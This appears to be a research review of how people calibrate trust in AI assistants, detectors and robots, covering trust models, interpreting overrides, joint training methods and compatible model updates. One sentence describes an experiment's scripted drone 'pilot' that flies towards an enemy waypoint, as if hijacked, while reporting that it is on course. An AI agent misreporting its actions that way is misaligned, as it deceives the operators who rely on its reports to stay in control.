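In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues tested such a model against the choices of 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, people chose between help from an automatic assistant, which pointed towards the target at once but was right only 70% of the time, and help from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds to answer. Cues on the screen, such as the age of the assistant's data, showed when it would fail.

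The model chose the source with the shorter predicted search. Blaha and colleagues gave the model standard settings for human memory and three made-up experiences to start from. When people chose the assistant, it was usually reliable, and the model matched their average success in all four versions of the task. In the two versions with only one kind of cue, the model rejected a reliable assistant more often than people did.

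At the end of each version, people estimated how reliable the assistant had been. On average they guessed too high, and so did the model when Blaha and colleagues read out its general expectation. This is a good result for a model that had never seen those estimates, but it concerns averages over a small group, and a trainer needs estimates for one person. The model also contains no trust variable. Blaha and colleagues regard trust as an attitude separate from these memory processes, so they predicted expected reliability, which is only part of trust.

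Gonzalez's group has produced less evidence about trust than her projects might suggest. Her curriculum vitae (Gonzalez, 2025) lists an Army project on cognitive models of trust, which ran from 2011 to 2016, and TRUST'M, which brought her group about $340,000. Aptima credits her and her colleagues with the trust models behind TRUST'M but reports no test of them. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes another instance-based trust model, for dispatchers of driverless metro trains, and notes that it lacked validation.

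Chaparro Osman and colleagues planned for the ALFRED assistant to step in when a user responded to an article differently than such a model predicted. But a user may also reject an article because it is poor.

### Choosing between the models

The review *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,916 papers from 2013 to 2023 and kept 101 that tested a mathematical model of trust in an experiment. They cover both a robot's trust in others and a person's trust in a robot. The review excluded models that came only from a regression on ratings in an earlier study, because no robot had used them to make a decision.

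Vinanzi and colleagues describe two main approaches. Deterministic models calculate a single value for trust, usually from performance. Probabilistic models, such as OPTIMo, calculate how likely each possible value is, which is useful when the evidence conflicts. If a drone keeps failing but its supervisor keeps pressing "trust gained", OPTIMo can assign substantial probability to both high and low trust.

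The table compares the models a trainer is most likely to consider.

| Model | Data needed | What the trainer can read from it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model | Machine's successes and failures, some ratings, records of earlier users | Totals of good and bad experience, and the weight of each | Error of 0.072 with a rating every ten trials |
| Two-state model | Choices and outcomes, with some ratings to check the labels | Chance that trust is high | Depends on the task and the fitted values |
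| OPTIMo | Performance, interventions, outside causes, button presses, ratings | Probability of each level of trust, and what moves it | Error of 0.12 per session, or 0.16 every three seconds |
| Instance-based learning | Cues, choices and outcomes for every case | Which memories produce an expectation | Matched average choices in most conditions |

The errors come from different tasks and different amounts of data, so they can't be used to rank the models. Guo and Yang's direct comparison can't either, because it left out OPTIMo's data on interventions.

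The Beta model with a forgetting factor is probably the best starting point for the analyst, because it needs the least data. A trainer should add the analyst's choices to the model only if they improve predictions of her later ratings. Instance-based learning is worth the effort if her trust depends strongly on the type of image.

### What an override can mean

An override may show that the analyst's trust is low, that the image is hard, or that she has become good enough to catch the detector's mistakes. Suppose her override rate rises from 10% to 30%. In the two-state example, this would happen if her trust had gone from always high to high only half the time, or if it had stayed high but she now had good reason to reject 30% of the answers. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because a longer log would give a more precise override rate but wouldn't show the cause of the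 increase.

The timing of overrides is weak evidence of their cause. Overrides that cluster just after the detector's errors suggest a loss of trust, while a slow rise in overrides over several weeks suggests growing skill. But errors also cluster when images are hard, and trust can decline slowly too.

A wrong assumption about difficulty can change the trust estimate a great deal. Suppose that on hard images the analyst relies on the detector 60% of the time when her trust is high and 40% of the time when it is low. An override on a hard image then lowers the chance of high trust from 0.60 to 0.50. A model that ignores difficulty would lower it to 0.23.

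Growing skill is the most troublesome cause in co-training because the training is meant to produce it. As the analyst improves, she should override the detector more often, and a simple model will then estimate that her trust is falling. A machine that adapts to that estimate could press her to rely on it more, even though she should now rely on it less.

Trust can also change when behaviour does not. When Xu had people supervise the drone through the same scenarios twice, they intervened about as often the second time, but their trust ratings had clearly changed. A model based only on their interventions would not have detected this change.

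### Separating the causes

Skill is the easiest cause to measure. The trainer can withhold the detector's answer on a random one in ten images and record how often the analyst is right without it. For single cases, *Who Should I Trust* (2023) builds an approximate model of a person's decision rules, lets the person correct it, and uses it to estimate how often they would be right on similar cases, giving the most similar cases the most weight. If the analyst would be right on 90% of images like this one, her skill is enough to explain an override. If she would be right on only 55%, an override probably means she trusts the detector too little or herself too much. The trainer can distinguish these by asking how many of 100 such images she expects the detector to get right, and how many she expects to get right herself.

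To control for image difficulty, the trainer can bring back images of a known type at intervals, with the same advice as before. The trainer can also have the analyst choose, before she sees an image, whether she wants the detector's help, as Blaha and colleagues did with their assistant. Her choice then can't be a reaction to that image or to a disagreement with the detector about it, though it still depends on how much she trusts her own skill.

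The log should also include workload, changes of task and anything else that could cause an override. OPTIMo records outside causes for this purpose. For the participant described above, a change of target made an intervention almost certain even at full trust, so an intervention at that moment provided almost no information about trust.

Asking the analyst directly is still useful if the trainer does it rarely, for example only when the estimated chance of high trust is close to 0.5. Xu's participants, who had to answer every few seconds, reported pressing the wrong button by accident.

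Together, these measurements give each cause a different pattern:

| Cause of more overrides | Her accuracy without advice | Overrides on familiar types of image | Accuracy she expects from the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trust | Unchanged | Rise | Falls |
| Harder images | Falls on the new images | Unchanged | Unchanged for familiar types |
| Growing skill | Rises | Rise where she has improved | Unchanged |

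The causes can also occur together. If the analyst's accuracy without advice rises in the same month that her expectation of the detector falls, the trainer shouldn't attribute all the extra overrides to either change. If the detector was also retrained that month, her lower expectation might be correct for the new version.

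## Building trust through joint training

Once a trainer knows how much the analyst trusts her detector, the trainer can try to bring that trust closer to the level the detector's reliability warrants. There are five main methods: telling people the machine's limits, letting them see it fail, practising coordination with it, swapping roles, and giving feedback on whether the person or the machine was right. These are listed roughly in order of the time and preparation they need. A briefing takes ten minutes, while feedback needs a stock of images with known answers and about an hour of the analyst's time, so most trainers will want to consider the methods in that order.

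Few experiments compare different kinds of training. In most that do, the machine never learned or had stopped learning by the time researchers asked people about trust.

### Telling people the machine's limits

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of training. They recruited 60 people for 30 teams, which flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. Participants thought the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but a person working for the researchers played the role from another room, sending scripted text messages.

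Every team spent half an hour on slides and 40 minutes on a practice mission, then flew five missions of 40 minutes each. Ten teams received each kind of training:

- Control training covered the basics of the task.
- Limits training (Johnson and colleagues call it calibration training) added a warning. The slides described the pilot as "still in development", prone to mistakes and in need of persistence. In the practice mission the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told participants to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning.
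- Coordination training encouraged participants to share essential information. In the practice mission the pilot also set an example, sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60.

The researchers planted two failures in each of the five missions except the first, which had none. Three of the eight failures were the pilot's. It failed to understand a message and kept asking for the same information, it set the wrong speed and altitude, and in the last mission it flew towards an enemy waypoint, as if hijacked, while reporting that it was on course. Four were equipment failures, such as the photographer losing the flight data. Johnson and colleagues excluded the eighth from their analysis because it combined both kinds.

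After the first and fifth missions, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" from 1 to 5. After the fifth, teams with limits training trusted the pilot significantly more than control teams did. They also trusted it more than teams with coordination training, though this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Trust among teams with limits training had stayed about the same since the first mission. Answers to eight further questions about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly between the three kinds of training. Teams with limits training were also no better than control teams at overcoming the pilot's failures or photographing targets efficiently.

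Johnson and colleagues conclude that limits training appeared to calibrate trust, but their data show only that it kept one rating higher. They didn't compare what people expected of the pilot with what it did. The pilot followed the same script in all the missions after training, so if the teams ended with different levels of trust, they can't all have been right, and the ratings don't show which were. The final questionnaire came straight after the hijacking, and people whose trust survived it may have been well prepared or too forgiving.

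The experiment was also a poor test of whether accurate trust improves performance. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so a team that doubted the pilot could either keep trying to communicate with it or give up. The analyst can overrule her detector on any image, so knowing its limits may help her more than knowing the pilot's limits helped these teams, though nobody has shown that it does.

Her briefing should be more specific than the one in the experiment, so that she knows when to be careful. For example, it could say "right on 95% of daylight images and 45% of night images" instead of "prone to mistakes." People can still apply a specific warning too broadly, as participants did with the three perfect aircraft in the experiment that de Visser and colleagues describe.

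*Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) describes practice in BugWright2, a European project on inspection robots. It recommends that the people who built the robots explain each robot's abilities to everyone else before an inspection. It also credits briefings and debriefings during the project with "more calibrated trust levels". The paper reports experience rather than an experiment, but its advice is sensible because briefings take little effort and participants on such projects come from very different backgrounds.

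### Letting people see failures

Working successfully with a machine tends to raise trust in it. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust*, Bender, El Faramawy and colleagues (2021) had 15 people carry a table together with an autonomous robot designed to help older people with heavy lifting. Completing the task successfully raised their trust. A successful demonstration will therefore probably raise trust even in a machine that doesn't deserve it.

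The analyst could easily see an error-free demonstration by chance. If her detector is right on 95% of daylight images, she has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 20 of them. She would need 59 daylight images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The trainer can show her some errors more quickly by picking them out.

Hand-picked errors make the detector seem to fail more often than it does. If a trainee sees 20 images and the detector is wrong on ten of them, she will put its accuracy at 50%, which is far below its actual accuracy in daylight. The trainer should tell her that the errors were chosen on purpose and give her a separate, representative set of images for judging the detector's reliability.

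Researchers don't know how much seeing failures helps, as opposed to hearing about them. Johnson and colleagues combined a warning with a planted malfunction, so the effects of the two can't be separated in their results.

### Practising coordination

The coordination training in the drone experiment worked better than the limits training, at least for performance. Teams that received it overcame significantly more of the pilot's failures than control teams did and photographed targets more efficiently.

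Teams given coordination training also shared more information without being asked. Johnson and colleagues measured this with an anticipation ratio, the number of times team members sent information divided by the number of times they requested it. The ratio was higher after coordination training than after either alternative, even though the pilot returned to its slower script after the practice mission. A single practice mission with a more forthcoming partner seems to have changed how the people communicated for hours afterwards.

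Johnson and colleagues had instead expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, where it made no difference, and limits training to help with the pilot's failures. They suggest that overcoming the pilot's failures mostly took prompt and persistent communication, which the coordination teams had practised. Equipment failures required teams to find new routes for information, for example through a different team member, and none of the training covered that. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and ten teams per group is a small sample.

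Only coordination training improved how teams handled the pilot's failures, but it did not keep their trust high, and these teams ended up trusting the pilot less than teams given limits training did. A trainer who chose a course by its final trust score would therefore have picked one that did not improve how teams handled failures.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured exercises helped people understand their robot partner but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance.

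A comparable exercise for the analyst would change how the detector behaves during practice. The detector could immediately display its confidence and the lighting conditions, and prompt her for any missing information, such as when the image was taken. But a detector communicates much less than a pilot does, so she may learn less from its example.

### Swapping roles

In some human teams, members learn one another's jobs by doing them. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with a person and an industrial robot. The person's job was to place screws in three positions, and the robot's was to drill them. Some people wanted to place all the screws before any drilling, and others wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in place.

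The robot's plan depended on two sets of numbers. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) was the probability that situation *s* would become *s*′ after the robot took action *a*, which depended on what the person did next. *R*(*s*, *a*) was the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. When both worked in their normal roles, the robot observed the person and updated *T*. They then swapped, so that the person drilled and the robot placed screws in the way it had seen the person do it. Each time the person took action *a* in situation *s*, the robot increased the reward for that action by a constant *r*:

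new *R*(*s*, *a*) = old *R*(*s*, *a*) + *r*

The robot then worked out the plan with the highest expected reward. If the person always drilled each screw right after it was placed, the robot learned to do the same.

Nikolaidis and Shah randomly assigned 36 people either to swap roles with a robot or to teach it by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot always started with a plan that clearly differed from what the person wanted. After training in a simulator, everyone did the task with a real robot that used the plan it had learned, then filled in a questionnaire.

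| | Swapped roles | Rated the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| "I trusted Abbie [the robot] to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| "Abbie is trustworthy" (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.00 |
| Drilling actions that matched what the person wanted | 96% | 75% |
| Time the person spent waiting for the robot | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

All these differences were statistically significant. The waiting times come from 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Those who had swapped roles waited about 29% less. (Nikolaidis and Shah give the reduction as 41%, but that is how much longer the others waited.)

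The third row of the table makes the trust ratings hard to interpret. Role-swapping produced a robot that did what its partner wanted 96% of the time, so people had good reason to trust it more. That makes role-swapping a good way to teach a robot, but it doesn't show that people became better at judging one. To test whether they did, researchers could train people in both ways and then give everyone the same robot. Nikolaidis and Shah also asked about trust only once, at the end, after the robot had stopped learning.

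The method doesn't transfer directly to an image detector, because a drilling robot is supposed to follow its partner's preferences, while a detector that learns to give the analyst's answers will repeat her mistakes. The change of perspective is still worth keeping. The analyst could try to predict the detector's answer before she sees it, which would test whether she knows where it tends to go wrong. The engineers should not retrain the detector on those predictions.

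### When person and machine adapt to each other

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed research published before January 2024 and found that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. However, a machine can adapt to its partner without learning anything new about the task. Their table of 77 papers lists trust among the concepts behind several studies, one of which had only ten participants. A study can draw on trust in this way without measuring it.

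One of the larger experiments on their list is a 2016 study by Nikolaidis and others, in which 69 people recruited online helped a simulated robot to turn a table. There were two possible final positions, and the robot's was the better one. The researchers kept only people who initially preferred the worse position, then assigned them to one of three robots:

- A fixed robot always turned the table towards the better position, so people had to give in to finish the task.
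- A mutually adapting robot also started that way, but estimated from each move how willing its partner was to change. It held out with flexible people and gave way to stubborn ones.
- A role-swapping robot learned its partner's preference by the method that Nikolaidis and Shah had used.

With the mutually adapting robot, 13 of 23 people switched to the better position, compared with 6 of 23 with the role-swapping robot. People also rated the mutually adapting robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), and not appreciably less trustworthy than the role-swapping one. So the mutually adapting robot could steer people towards a better plan without losing much of their trust. But people only clicked buttons and watched short videos for two or three rounds, and they rated trustworthiness once.

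A later study, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), compared a mutually adapting robot with a fixed one and with one that always helped people reach their chosen goal. The robot that always helped received the highest trust ratings, though not significantly higher than the mutually adapting one. Its teams performed worst because people guided it towards the wrong goal. A detector that changed its answer whenever the analyst disagreed might well receive high trust ratings too, but it would never correct her mistakes.

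In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) developed a newer way to prepare a machine for partners who adapt. They first trained simulated partners to adapt to programs with fixed habits. They then stopped training these partners and trained the final program to work with them. In a cooking game where two players must agree on a recipe without talking, 25 people played with this program and with an existing one called PACE. They completed the dish in 79.6% of attempts with the new program and 52.0% with PACE. Their success rate also rose over the five attempts in a round with the new program but stayed flat with PACE. Participants rated their workload and how adaptive the program was, but not how much they trusted it.

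*NestRL* also shows how training together can go wrong. Programs that had learned the game together succeeded every time with their training partners, but only 18.75% of the time with programs they hadn't trained with. They had apparently developed signals that other programs couldn't interpret. A person and a machine may not develop such habits to the same degree, but a trainer whose detector has adapted to one analyst should still check that it works for other analysts.

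| Study | Did the researchers measure trust? | Was the machine learning at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Yes, after the first and last missions | No, a hidden person played the machine |
| Nikolaidis and Shah | Yes, once at the end | During training, but not in the final task |
| Table-carrying experiment (2016) | Yes, once at the end | Only the role-swapping robot, and not in the final task |
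| *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* | Yes | No, it adjusted to the person with a plan computed beforehand |
| *NestRL* | No | No, it adjusted to the person after its training had finished |

None of these experiments tracked a person's trust while the machine was getting better at the task, which is the analyst's situation. Maathuis and Cools model this with equations in which human expertise, AI competence and trust change together during a military planning exercise. But their simulation had no human participants, so it can't show how real people's trust would respond.

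Trainers can fill the gap by asking about improvement separately from trust. The questionnaire in *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) included "The robot's performance improved over time" along with almost the same two trust statements that Nikolaidis and Shah used. If the analyst agrees that the detector has improved but her trust hasn't risen, the trainer can rule out a failure to notice and look for another reason.

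### Giving feedback on who was right

A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't*. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better partner working alone. They tended to outperform the better partner when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. Explaining the AI's answers made no clear difference.

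Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the review and found that most gave participants no chance to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback.

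Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. Synergy is the team's performance minus that of the better partner, divided by the standard deviation. Zero means the team matched its better partner, and a negative number means it did worse.

| Conditions | Results | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
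| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Teams that had both explanations and feedback tended to outperform their better partner working alone, while teams that had only explanations did clearly worse than that partner. The advantage for teams with both is uncertain, because its interval includes zero and its 24 results come from at most four studies. The difference between explanations with and without feedback is better supported, at 0.60 with an interval from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

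Explanations and feedback might work best together because feedback can help people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. Suppose a version of the detector is right 85% of the time and highlights the part of the image that decided its answer. In 60 of 100 images it highlights the body of a vehicle and is right 95% of the time. In the other 40 it highlights a shadow and is right only 70% of the time. Both kinds of highlight look equally convincing until the analyst gets feedback and sees about 1 error in 20 body images and 6 in 20 shadow images. She can then learn to check the shadow images herself.

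Under the scoring used earlier, an analyst who is right on 90% of images earns 4 points per image by working alone and 2.5 by accepting all of this detector's answers. If she accepts its answers only when it highlights the body, she earns 6.1. Without highlights, she could still learn from feedback that the detector is right 85% of the time, but it would be much harder for her to work out which answers to doubt.

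### Why the feedback result is only a correlation

None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The reanalysis therefore compares studies with feedback to studies without it, and these also differ in their tasks, participants and AI performance. The 2024 review found that teams do better in tasks where people outperform the AI. If researchers tended to give feedback in such tasks, studies with feedback would show more synergy even if the feedback taught participants nothing.

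Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating their analysis, adding the study characteristics from the original review one at a time. The direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions. That is reassuring, but these analyses can't account for differences that nobody recorded. And because the most interesting figure is based on so few studies, one unusual task could greatly affect it.

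In three datasets that recorded every answer, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. This evidence is more relevant to a trainer because it tracks the same people over time.

The reanalysis appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Its announcement, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), acknowledges that only experiments can establish the cause and that nobody yet knows how far the findings apply to chatbots, which could tailor feedback to each person. Feedback probably makes people's expectations of a machine more accurate, but the reanalysis examined performance, not trust, and didn't test this.

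### A session plan for the analyst

The plan below is for a new analyst and the early detector. The analyst is right on 60% of images when she works alone, and the detector is right on 95% of daylight images and 45% of night images. The plan takes about two and a quarter hours, plus breaks. The last column gives the basis for each step.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
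| 1. Starting point | She fills in the trust questionnaire and estimates how many of 100 daylight and 100 night images the detector will get right | 5 | Judgement |
| 2. Limits | The trainer gives her the detector's accuracy by day and by night and explains the difference | 10 | Evidence from one experiment that a warning kept a trust rating higher, but not that it improved performance |
| 3. Failures | She studies ten errors, knowing that the trainer picked them | 10 | Judgement, since the one experiment combined failures with a warning |
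| 4. Coordination | She practises a fixed routine in which the detector promptly shows its confidence and asks for missing details | 15 | Evidence from teams with a hidden human pilot, and judgement that it applies to a detector |
| 5. Role swap | She predicts the detector's answers to 20 images before seeing them | 10 | Judgement, loosely based on experiments with robots that learned preferences |
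| 6. Feedback | For each of 80 images, she answers, sees the detector's answer and highlights, makes a final decision and learns the truth | 40 | Correlational evidence |
| 7. Test | She works through 60 new images in the same way, but without learning the truth | 30 | Judgement |
| 8. Review | She gives a short trust rating and repeats her estimates, then goes through the results with the trainer | 15 | Project experience and theory |

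The engineers should leave the detector unchanged for the whole session. This is a judgement, based on the fact that almost all the evidence comes from machines that stayed the same while people were assessing them. The trainer should also use archived images, because people learn best from accurate, immediate feedback, and in real intelligence work the correct answer may not be known for weeks.

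The 80 feedback images should be half day and half night if that is the mix she will see at work. She can then expect to see about 2 detector errors by day and 22 at night, enough to learn that she should treat the detector's answers differently in the two conditions. The 60 test images should include about 17 cases where the detector is right and she is wrong, and 11 where she is right and the detector is wrong. Nearly all of those 11 will be night images, so the test will provide very little evidence of whether she can catch the detector's rare mistakes by day.

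The trainer should write down beforehand what a good result would be. The trainee's estimates should end up close to 95 and 45, and she should be relying on the detector by day. At night she should pass images to someone more experienced or, if she can't, decide for herself, since relying on the detector would lose 17.5 points per image instead of 11. The trainer shouldn't set a target for her trust rating.

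In *Toward a Theory of Human-AI Co-Learning and Trustworthiness*, Diedrich, Riccio and colleagues (2023) recommend focusing the review on observable behaviour. They draw on US Army training, where soldiers rate one another against short descriptions of specific acts. They argue that the same approach would work for AI, but they haven't tested this. The analyst and her trainer could look for images where the detector was wrong but showed low confidence, which counts in its favour, and images where it was confidently wrong. They should do this only after she has given her final rating and estimates, because the discussion will otherwise change her answers.

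A trainer with many analysts could also run the experiment missing from the 74 studies. Everyone would follow the same plan, but in step 6 a random half would learn the correct answer after each image and the others only after the test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations in the test results, the trainer would need about 44 analysts in each half. Few courses are that large, but the trainer could combine several classes if they all used the same version of the detector.

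## Keeping trust accurate while the machine changes

The session plan keeps the detector fixed, but the engineers will eventually retrain it. An update that improves the detector overall can still make the team perform worse. This happened when the analyst kept accepting daylight answers from a retrained detector that had become less accurate by day.

### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right:

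compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose an old version of the detector is right on 80 of 100 images and a new one is right on 90. The new version corrects 18 of the old version's 20 errors but fails on 8 of the 80 images the old version got right, so compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The analyst expects the detector to be right on those 80 images, so she is likely to accept the 8 new errors.

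A score of 0.90 sounds good, but it is close to the worst this update could get. The new version makes only 10 errors, so even if all of them were new, the score would be 70/80, or 0.875. (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives 0 as the score when all the errors are new. By its own formula, that happens only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right.)

Comparing the score with the new version's accuracy is more useful. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new one would be right on about 90% of any group of images, including the original 80. So if the score is no higher than the new version's accuracy, the new version is no more likely to be right on images the old one got right than on other images.

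The score also counts cases where nobody relies on the machine. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it makes no new errors in cases where a particular person trusts the machine and the old version was right. If the analyst examines every night image herself, new errors at night do her little harm.

### Training the new version to protect old successes

Ordinary training ignores which cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance, to the quantity that training minimises:

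total loss = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the new version's answers are. *D* is the same loss counted only on cases that the old version got right, and *λ* sets the weight of *D*. When *λ* is 1, a mistake on one of the original 80 images counts twice as much as the same mistake on one of the other 20.

According to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), raising *λ* will probably raise compatibility and lower accuracy. The paper adapts this trade-off to each user's history, which makes sense if one analyst sees mostly ports and another mostly deserts, though the engineers would then have more versions to maintain.

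### What incompatible updates do to a team

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents each time they accepted a correct answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents each time they accepted a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn where Marvin failed, such as on blue squares.

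After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. If the remaining errors fell within the old pattern, for example only on small blue squares, teams did better than before. If the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, teams did worse than those that kept the original version. Their performance dropped after the update, then levelled off as workers learned the new pattern.

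This is good evidence that a more accurate machine can make a team worse, but the game measured performance, not trust. Players also learned the result of every decision immediately, while the analyst may wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right. Biswas and colleagues cite a study by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback used rules of thumb that could lead them to rely on the machine too much or too little.

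Ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The later models performed better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. When the researchers added the penalty, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, and later gains reduced it more.

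An update that barely changes accuracy can still change many answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of small language models fine-tuned for the same tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.7% with Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2. Yet 10.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong, a compatibility of 0.86, and about as many changed from wrong to right.

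Echterhoff and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the new model. During training, the adapted model learned to imitate the new version on words it predicted correctly and the old version on the rest. The share of answers that went from right to wrong fell to 6.1% and accuracy rose to 79.5%, so protecting old behaviour doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The gain may have come from combining knowledge from both versions.

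When the old model was very weak, the adapter lowered the new model's accuracy and prevented hardly any new errors. Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school maths problems and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%, which fell to 27.0% with the adapter. All these models are out of date, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The experiments also involved no users, so they can't show how such changes affect anyone's trust.

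### Whether people notice

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs from the results of a face-recognition search. In each of eight trials, the search used either a 2017 model or a much better 2021 one, and nobody told participants which. In 48.9% of comparisons, participants judged correctly whether the model had changed, which is about as well as guessing. They reported a change 57% of the time when there was one and 62% when there wasn't, even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one only 20.

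An update can apparently help people a good deal without their noticing it. In Mohanty and colleagues' study, people found 62.6% of the true matches in the new model's results and 56.1% in the old model's, and accepted false matches about as often with both. The researchers call this a minimal improvement, but these figures leave out true matches that the search never returned. In their benchmark, the new model found 76% of true matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying the rates for the two stages suggests that people found very roughly 48% of all true matches with the new model and 30% with the old one.

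Mohanty and colleagues also studied the models in real use for two weeks. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such photographs, could switch between the two models. They knew which was new but not how it differed. They preferred the new one for 54 of 100 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. They invented explanations for the differences. Two users suspected that the old model gave more weight to hats, and another thought the new one might be using text in the pictures.

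The diaries covered only two weeks and recorded usefulness rather than trust. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code cover several months but don't measure trust either. To find out whether trust stays accurate through a series of updates, researchers would have to ask the same people, before and after each update, how accurate they expect the machine to be.

### Showing people what changed

People are poor at spotting a harmful update unless someone picks the right examples to show them. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected the moves of a simulated agent in a grid game. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

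One group watched both agents on the board where the group had just given corrections. When an update made the agent worse overall, this group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time. Another group watched the agents on a board chosen to make them differ as much as possible, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so a trainer can't find the better demonstration by asking people which they like.

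Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board because they knew the true scores. An engineer with archived images whose correct answers are known is in a similar position.

Stated trust can change after an update even if the machine's recommendations don't. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports loan experiments in which about 800 people judged 15 applications before an update and 15 after it. Everyone got the same recommendations, but the AI gave different reasons after the update. Trust ratings tended to rise when the new reasons fitted what people already believed about loans, and to fall when they didn't. There was no reliable change in how often people followed the AI. If the retrained detector highlights different parts of the picture, the analyst's trust rating may change for that reason alone, so the trainer needs to look at her choices too.

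### Weighing accuracy against compatibility

Preserving a machine's old behaviour can mean giving up accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly people can learn where the new version makes errors. Suppose the old version is right on all 80 daylight images and wrong on all 20 night images. The analyst accepts its answers on the daylight images and examines the night images herself. As before, accepting a right answer earns 10 points, accepting a wrong one loses 40, and examining an image herself earns 4.

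The new version fails on 8 snowy daylight images and 2 foggy night images. The engineers could instead use the penalty to train a compatible version, which gets the 5 moonlit night images right and makes no new errors.

| Version | Accuracy | Compatibility | Points per 100 images with her old habits | Points once she has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | – | 880 | 880 |
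| Compatible update | 85% | 1.00 | 880 | 910 |
| More accurate update | 90% | 0.90 | 480 | 940 |

If she needs 100 images to learn either pattern, she scores 400 points fewer with the more accurate update than with the compatible one while she is learning, and 30 points more per 100 images afterwards. She needs about 1,300 further images to make up the loss. In general, she needs *nd*/*g* further images, where *n* is the number of images she needs to learn the pattern, *d* is the points she loses on each of them and *g* is the points she gains on each image afterwards. If the engineers will retrain again before then, they should choose the compatible update. But if a good briefing lets her learn the pattern in 10 images, she makes up the loss after about 130 more.

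Newcomers have no habits from the old version that an update could disrupt. Someone who accepted every answer would average 0 points per 100 images with the old version, 250 with the compatible one and 500 with the more accurate one. A unit with high staff turnover should therefore favour accuracy over compatibility. Engineers should do the same if their old version was poor, as Phi 1 was, because it has few successes to preserve. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the Bansal work, recommends explaining the change to users when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

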